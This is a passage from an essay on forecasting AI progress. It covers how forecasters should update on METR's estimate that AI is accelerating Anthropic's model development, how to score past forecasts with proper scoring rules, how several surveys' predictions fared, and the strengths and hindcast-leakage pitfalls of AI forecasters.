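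Most of the series can't show whether the team overreacted, because it consists of median dates, and dates have no fixed scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when people report only the expected value of a quantity, any sequence of reports could come from a rational forecaster, and medians have much the same problem. A test would need repeated probabilities for one fixed event. Even then, Kokotajlo's latest revision would not show whether he overreacted. If his credence in a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 went from 0.50 to, say, 0.85, the movement would be 0.1225 and the uncertainty would also fall by 0.1225. The two are always equal for a step that starts at 50%, because 2π − 1 is zero when π is 0.5.

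The direction of the revisions doesn't show much either. In April, August and November, the team moved its dates earlier. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. Someone who is slowly learning that a trend has changed may also revise in one direction for a while, even though they couldn't have predicted the direction.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. They cited METR's new suite, the results of newly measured models including Opus 4.6, and further analysis. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching the lower threshold takes 1.6 fewer doublings,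 or about six months less at his new rate.

Opus 4.6 therefore affected his forecast twice, through its measured horizon and through its usefulness in practice. This is fine if the two are separate evidence, but it is double counting if he was impressed mainly by the horizon. The switch to version 1.1 corrected the team's view of past growth but wasn't evidence of a new speed-up.

Other evidence pointed to slower progress than AI 2027 depicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

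In August the team switched to extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did this because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Their dates became only slightly earlier, but they felt somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from a new METR assessment, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

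A result like that should reduce trust in the model as well as change its output. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the August model, under which such a speed-up had a 4% chance, and 10% confident in another account, under which it had a 30% chance. After the speed-up, the weights are 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so confidence in the model falls to about 55%.

One of the team's new forecasts kept the old model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. This method applies Bayes' rule by simulation, and it gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. However, the remaining futures come from the part of the model that its makers had considered least likely and so had the least reason to check. The team also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and began investigating why the model had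 been wrong. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Whether the November revision was too large depends on how strong METR's evidence was. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

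METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. The 1.9-fold speed-up on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

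METR also guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI itself, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

For an outsider, the claim about the cause has the weakest support, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company told METR it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers, but METR kept the right to disclose when its findings depended on redacted material.

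A forecaster can still treat METR's conclusion as testimony and estimate how likely METR would be to reach it if it were true and if it were false. If those probabilities are 70% and 20%, the likelihood ratio is 3.5, which raises a 30% credence that AI is the main cause to 60%. Reading about the same assessment in the Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, shouldn't raise the credence further.

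The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models caused the frontier of the Epoch index to rise faster in 2024, around the time the company introduced models trained to reason. Anthropic's progress on the index didn't accelerate then, but it did by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

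Both explanations predict roughly the doubling that METR measured, so the doubling doesn't favour either, but they predict different trends from here. A late benefit from reinforcement learning should give a steeper but straight line, like the one OpenAI's models followed after 2024. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no change of pace. dprkay's best guess was that Anthropic had only recently reached twice the earlier pace, after progressing at about 1.5 times that pace for much of 2026.

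People also disagreed about how surprised to be. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reasoned that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' output, because progress also depends on computing power. She estimated that AI might be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that staff had informally reported.

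Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor updates. He thought that anyone who needed a major one had probably made a mistake earlier, because AI companies had been saying the same thing and Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5-fold six weeks before. This argument, which is also Carlsmith's, is persuasive to the extent that the earlier statements were credible. But companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, so an outside check can be much stronger evidence than the statement it confirms.

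### Which belief should move

A forecaster updating on the METR report needs to say which belief the report bears on. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two beliefs. He moved strongly towards thinking that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. But he moved only moderately towards thinking that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

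The second belief depends on whether a feedback loop is strong enough to speed up with a fixed supply of computing power. Davidson splits the loop into three links:

1. **Better AI provides more research labour.** A moderate rise in capability had led to a large rise in useful labour, so he now thinks this link is much stronger than he did.
2. **More labour produces more total research effort.** Some economists hold that extra labour achieves little without extra computing power for experiments. On that view, progress shouldn't have doubled when only the growth in labour had sped up, so the evidence counts strongly against it. It doesn't count against the view that computing power will become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always found more plausible. He made only a minor update here.
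3. **More effort produces better AI.** Some recent progress came from advances that were unusually easy to make, such as the gains from reinforcement learning. He now thinks this link is a little stronger.

The credences in these links also depend on each other. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI supplied the extra labour has to explain the speed-up some other way, and so should update more on the third link. Davidson remains unsure whether sustained acceleration will happen, and he is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

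Which link is strongest matters much less for the capability question about 2028, because either explanation of the speed-up makes a doubling time below 150 days more likely. But the credence of 0.70 was dated 5 December 2026, a month after METR published the assessment. A forecaster who had already taken the assessment into account shouldn't raise the credence for it again.

### Naming the evidence in advance and keeping a log

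It's easier to judge evidence fairly before seeing it. For example, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic's staff as a fourfold speed-up in everything they do, including meetings and thinking, but commits its writer to radically shorter timelines if it was. In November, Cotra estimated that the speed-up was well above fourfold.

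The trigger has to be clear enough for people to agree on whether it has happened. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress about twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed a separate early warning threshold in the policy.

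A forecaster with a credence of 0.70 on the capability question could write a table like this one, which uses illustrative numbers. The event is METR's first estimate, by the end of June 2027, of the doubling time for record-setting public models released since November 2026.

| METR's estimate | Chance of this result | Likelihood ratio for "yes" | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days or less | 50% | 2.25 | 0.84 |
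| 121 to 200 days | 25% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| More than 200 days | 15% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| No estimate | 10% | 1 | 0.70 |

Multiplying each new credence by its chance and adding the results gives 0.42 + 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.70, so the table satisfies the martingale rule. If the total were 0.76, the forecaster would need to change the starting credence or some of the planned revisions. The ratios are modest because an early estimate would rest on few models and the question covers two full years.

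When a result arrives, the forecaster can follow the same steps each time:

1. Check that it's new, and not another report of evidence already counted or a new measurement of old models.
2. Look up the planned likelihood ratio. If the result wasn't on the list, estimate its probability under each hypothesis before working out the new credence.
3. Ask whether any hypothesis made the result reasonably likely. If none did, add one or assume more noise.
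4. Log the date, the old and new credences, the evidence, the ratio and the reason. Record changes of method or wording separately from changes caused by evidence.

An entry might read: "20 June 2027, 0.70 to 0.84. METR's newest suite gives 105 days. I applied the ratio of 2.25 that I set in December. No earlier entry uses these models." If METR later corrects that figure to 130 days, the forecaster can return to 0.70 and apply the ratio for the second row instead, which gives 0.60.

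## Scoring past credences and learning from the record

Forecasters who keep a dated log of their credences can score themselves once the outcomes are known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability that a trend will hold and the outcome, which is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better on both.

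| Stated credence | Brier, trend holds | Brier, trend fails | Logarithmic, trend holds | Logarithmic, trend fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

If one forecaster gives a 90% chance that a trend will hold and another gives 60%, the first does better on the Brier score by 0.15 if the trend holds and worse by 0.45 if it fails. Saying 90% therefore beats saying 60% on average only if such trends hold more than 75% of the time. On the logarithmic score, the break-even point is 77%.

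Both are proper scoring rules, which means people get the best expected score by stating their true credence. The absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome is not a proper rule. Someone with a credence of 0.7 who states q would expect a difference of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest when q is 1, so they would do best by claiming to be certain.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat extreme credences differently. If a trend fails, forecasters who said 99% and 99.9% get similar Brier scores (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 100% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. This is a good reason to use the logarithmic score when a break in the trend would do serious harm, though one badly worded question can then ruin a long record.

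The logarithmic score is also closely related to Bayes' rule, because the difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a trend a 90% chance of holding and another gives it 60%. The odds that the first has the better model rise by a factor of only 1.5 (0.9/0.6) if the trend holds, but fall by a factor of four (0.4/0.1) if it fails.

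Researchers also use proper scoring rules to compare statistical models. Fithian refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with task length. The resulting time horizons scored better on data held back from the fitting.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecast of a quantity needs a score that takes account of how far off it was. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this by extending the Brier score. For any threshold x, the forecast implies a probability F(x) that the outcome will be at or below x. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds:

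$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

Here y is the outcome, and **1**[x ≥ y] is 1 when the threshold x is at or above y and 0 when it is below. The score is in the same units as x. If a forecaster names a single value with no spread, the score is the distance between that value and the outcome. A very wide distribution scores badly even if its centre is right, and a very narrow one scores badly if the outcome falls outside it. For time horizons, it makes sense to measure x in doublings, because an error of 10 hours matters much more when the horizon is 5 hours than when it is 500.

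The CRPS measures the size of an error but not its kind. To identify the kind, a forecaster can record the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. Over many forecasts, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. If too many fall in both tails, the intervals were too narrow, and if too many fall in the middle, they were too wide. If most fall near the top, the forecasts were too low.

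### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record for the 50% time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon METR would report by 31 December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case the faster recent pace continued.

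Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra wrote that this forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

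In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new suite. To score the January forecast, we can fit a bell curve to it, with the horizon measured in doublings.

1. Her 80th percentile, 40 hours, is 0.74 doublings above her median. In a normal distribution the 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations above the median, so her standard deviation on the upper side is 0.74/0.84, or about 0.88 doublings.
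2. The result, 27 hours, is 0.17 doublings above her median. That is 0.19 standard deviations, which puts it near her 58th percentile.
3. A result of 100 hours would be 2.06 doublings above her median, or 2.35 standard deviations, near her 99th percentile.

The January forecast's CRPS is about 0.2 doublings if the result is 27 hours, close to the best possible for a distribution this wide, and about 1.6 if the result is 100 hours. Cotra gave no spread for her March guess. If we centre it on 100 hours and give it the January forecast's spread, it scores about 1.4 against METR's 27 hours, so by this measure her revision made the forecast much worse.

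The January forecast was about what METR would report, so 27 hours is the right figure for scoring it, at least until the year ends. If METR measured a model exactly on its current trend on 31 December, the horizon would be about 35 hours, near the 73rd percentile of her forecast.

But she made the forecast while looking at the old suite, and the new one has different tasks. Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours is fivefold growth. At the pace METR measured on the new suite, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. That is one doubling more than she expected and falls near her 87th percentile. Both verdicts can be correct if the same model gets a shorter horizon on the new suite than on the old one. The March guess is harder to settle because it was about the true horizon on tasks like those in the old suite, and METR considers that suite's measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

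The level of the new horizons is also uncertain. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most human completion times in the new suite are estimates. If these were off by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler calculated for the old suite, the result could fall anywhere from Cotra's 10th percentile to her 94th.

She also expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 during the year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the OpenAI model scored 166, which is 12 points of the expected 15-point rise, although companies have released newer models since. Her median forecast of $110 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was probably too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic together had already reached $100 billion in July.

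### Why twenty questions can be worth two

Most of Cotra's forecasts depend on how fast AI improved in 2026, so they tend to be wrong together. If n outcomes each have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is the same as for a smaller number of independent outcomes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 20 questions and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

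Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of 20 claims and only 12 come true. If the claims were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would see 12 or fewer come true only about 3% of the time, so there would be good reason to suspect overconfidence. If each pair of claims had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the share that comes true would be about 29 percentage points, and a result of 60% would be unremarkable.

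A forecaster who states 80% but is right 65% of the time needs about 28 independent questions for the gap to reach two standard deviations. Forecasters who want to measure their calibration should therefore include questions on unrelated subjects and keep forecasting for several years. The correlation of 0.5 is only an example, but a dozen survey questions about one year of AI progress clearly provide much less information than a dozen independent questions would.

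### The long-range surveys

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on long-range questions for four months. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They forecast when an AI would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, do well on interview-level programming problems and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in at most 100 hours of play. The median date was 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts.

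The samples for these questions were much smaller than 169. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts gave dates, and nine of the experts specialised in AI. Only five AI specialists answered a related question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists. Their median was 9%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters.

Neither forecast has reached its date, but a forecaster's credences can contradict each other before anyone knows the outcome. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median of 3.8% to the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The same number gave a median of 3% to this happening before 2100. The second probability can't be lower than the first, since anything that happens before 2070 also happens before 2100. The 58 experts' medians were further apart, at 16% for 2070 and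 10% for 2100. The organisers paid no rewards for accuracy in this survey, so people may have answered quickly, and the two questions were worded differently. Even so, answers this inconsistent don't deserve much weight.

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a larger sample of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the researchers' median year for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

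A median date can't be scored directly because it doesn't give a probability for 2026. If the chance of success were the same every year, a median 30 years away would imply about a 4.5% chance within the first two. Todd had given 7% for the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, human and AI superforecasters put the chance for that year at 5%. If an event happens, a credence of 5% in it gets a logarithmic score of 3.0, and the likelihood ratio favors a rival who said 30% by six to one. But these three forecasts were all about much the same event, so they count as little more than one miss.

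### The one-year survey

The AI Digest survey is easier to score because its deadline, the end of 2025, has passed. Epoch AI compared the medians with the results. On two of the tests, OpenAI's new o3 model raised the record while the survey was under way, and the table gives the higher starting score.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
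| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and too high on SWE-bench and public concern. Forecasters expected the share of the public who were concerned to grow about fivefold, but it grew by about half. Some who gave the highest figures for public concern expected job losses to alarm people.

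The Cybench error of 20 points is nearly three times the SWE-bench error of 7, but in log-odds it is less than twice as large (1.03 versus 0.55). Forecasters expected about half the actual improvement on Cybench and about twice the actual improvement on SWE-bench. Some thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, while the SWE-bench forecasts relied partly on the idea that companies were training their models for that test.

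The AI Digest also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. The medians' average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the void question about persuasion, which had a median of 40%, had resolved to "no", the average would have been 0.233. With so few questions, one decision about resolution can change whether the forecasts score better than answering 50% every time.

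The survey's 421 participants were atypical forecasters. Most came through the AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter, and half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half did no better on the survey than the rest. Cotra came third overall, even though she overestimated almost every benchmark score and predicted revenue of only about $17 billion.

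### The panel, the scenario and Todd's review

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and compared its forecasts with events in October 2026.

He had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. They also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the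 end of 2026, but the companies passed that level by July.

The AI Digest's forecasters had predicted 40% for FrontierMath by the end of 2025, so they were both earlier and more accurate than a panel whose members mostly expected less than 32% a year later. Whether forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics therefore depends a lot on the group.

AI 2027 mostly erred in the other direction, at least at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. An AI company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June as forecast. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year compared with a forecast of $18 billion.

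The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the better method. Weighting each prediction equally gives 75%, and the median prediction ran at 84% of the scenario's pace. For time horizons, the grade depends on which curve counts as the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from the team's model, but 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the team published, which contained an error. Anyone who plans to score a forecast later should save the exact numbers as well as the chart.

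The scenario's record has since become more mixed. Todd notes that the scenario's largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam found that the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 114 times as long as the figure from Google's. Those internal figures cover ordinary, messy work, so they are stronger evidence against the scenario's account of what AI can do in a job than against its forecast of test results.

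Greenblatt (2025) described another overestimate in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was about 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. Horizons did not exceed eight hours until the following February.

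That delay fits Todd's general finding that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. What the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

### Scoring before the deadline

Todd published his review in October 2026, more than two months before many of the forecasts were due. By then, a forecast of three hours by the end of the year was clearly too low, but a forecast of 60 hours could not be shown to be too high until the year was over. Scoring early will therefore reveal underestimates first, even if the forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. The same applies to the 2054 median, which an early arrival could show to be too late in 2026, but which can't be shown to be too early until after 2054.

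The forecasts whose deadlines had passed give a more balanced record. The AI Digest's medians were close on two of seven quantities, too low on three and too high on two. Most of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 were too fast. People who review forecasts also choose which ones to include, and they remember the large misses.

These effects can't explain everything, because a score of 94% against a forecast of 32% is too large an error to come from reading the results a few months early. Over the last two years, underestimates have probably been more common and larger than overestimates, mainly in mathematics, programming and revenue. But a count taken in October exaggerates the difference in frequency.

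### How far to shift the next forecast

Someone whose forecasts keep coming out too low has a reason to raise the next one only if the cause of the errors will persist. The errors may come from a lasting habit, such as expecting every fast trend to slow down, or from one surprising year that affected all the questions. How much to raise the next forecast depends on which is more likely.

In an invented case, 20 forecasts for the same year were one doubling too low on average, and the errors had a standard deviation s of one doubling. Before seeing the results, the forecaster thought that any lasting bias was probably small, with a standard deviation τ of half a doubling around zero. The best estimate of the bias is the average error multiplied by

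$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n_{\text{eff}}}$$

If the errors were independent, this fraction would be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or 0.83. The forecaster should then raise the next forecast by 0.83 doublings, from 24 hours to about 43. With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 questions count as only 1.9 independent ones, so the fraction is 0.32 and the forecast rises to 30 hours. A second year with the same average error would raise the fraction to about 0.49, while more questions about the first year would barely change it.

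A uniform correction like this treats every forecast as wrong in the same way. In the AI Digest survey, results on the four tests scored in percentages were on average 6.6 points above the median forecasts. Adding 6.6 points to all four medians would have reduced the average size of the error only from 10.1 points to 9.8, even though the correction was calculated from the results themselves, because it would have made the SWE-bench and FrontierMath forecasts worse.

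It's usually better to find out what went wrong. The revenue forecast, for example, started from $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, while revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the correct figure. So the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, which is 1.36 from the outdated starting point multiplied by 1.4 from the growth rate. Fresher data alone would have removed nearly half of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale.

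Todd identified two causes of the errors in his record. He had read test scores on the ordinary percentage scale instead of in log-odds, so he underrated early gains. Switching to log-odds corrects this where the error is large and changes little elsewhere. He also hadn't known in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and had often put his forecasts halfway between the faster rate and the old one. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

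The error from choosing the wrong rate grows with time. By METR's figures, time horizons have doubled 1.9 times a year over the long run and 4.1 times a year since 2024. If the faster rate continues, a forecast that uses the midpoint, 3.0 doublings a year, will be 1.1 doublings too low after one year and 2.2 too low after two. Adding 1.1 doublings to every forecast would remove the one-year error but only half of the two-year error, while raising the rate to 4.1 would remove both.

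A median halfway between the two rates was defensible in early 2025, though. If someone thinks two rates are equally likely, the outcome will probably land well away from the midpoint whichever is right, so the forecast's spread should include both. Expecting a return to the old rate can also be defensible. *METR Time Horizons* gave a specific reason to expect one in 2026 or 2027, and 2027 hasn't begun yet.

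Corrections to a forecast should also be limited to the subjects where it was wrong. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. It found no such speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning tasks that models do without outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Someone who had underestimated AI's scores on FrontierMath would have little reason to raise a forecast of how well AI will plan a wedding.

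A forecaster who has fixed the cause of a past error shouldn't also add a general correction for it. The illustrative credence of 0.70 on the capability question for 2028 already starts from the recent doubling time of 110 days, and its median of 125 days allows for only a slight slowdown. Raising the credence because people underestimated the speed-up of 2024 would count that speed-up twice. Cotra's jump from 24 hours to over 100 may also have been an overcorrection, since a single noisy measurement prompted much of it.

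### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts, and on standard questions about politics, economics and world events they match the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting tournament, on 20 August. He works with Preseen, a company that makes one of these systems, but a year earlier he wrote that AI could not compete with the best humans.

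The main advantage of AI forecasters is speed. De Neufville estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files. AI forecasters still make mistakes with probability and are sometimes overconfident, as people are. Alexander reports that the best ones are specialised systems and that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

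This success doesn't yet extend to every kind of question. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts around late 2025, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. A claim such as "the trend will hold if chip supply keeps growing" is a conditional forecast. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts he spoke to doubt that anything is wrong with the forecasters' methods. An AI system that relies on historical base rates may share the human tendency to predict that fast trends will slow down.

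Hindcasts can test an AI forecaster on thousands of past questions that already have answers, but a language model's training text may include those answers. A formula such as Farmer and Lafond's can be limited to the data up to 1990. If a language model was trained on text from 2026, its forecast of 2025 may draw on the actual outcome, even when someone asks it to forecast as if from 2024. Telling the model to ignore later information doesn't solve this, since that information can affect the forecast even if the response never mentions the outcome.

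A small leak of answers can make a big difference to the score. Suppose an AI forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.20 on questions whose answers it doesn't know, but remembers the answers to a fifth of the questions in a hindcast and scores zero on those. Its average falls to 0.16, which looks like a real gain in skill.

A model with an earlier training cutoff avoids this only if its web searches don't return later facts. Filtering by publication date isn't enough, because pages can be edited after they are published. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grading of AI 2027 in February 2026 and later added a note with data from July, which a search limited to pages published before March would still find. Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld result in its article on the AI Digest survey after publication.

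The safest test is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the answers, as the Metaculus Cup does, and score them once the answers are known. For a two-year trend that takes two years, so a forecaster who wants an AI system's help predicting 2028 has to judge the system mostly by its record on questions that resolve sooner.
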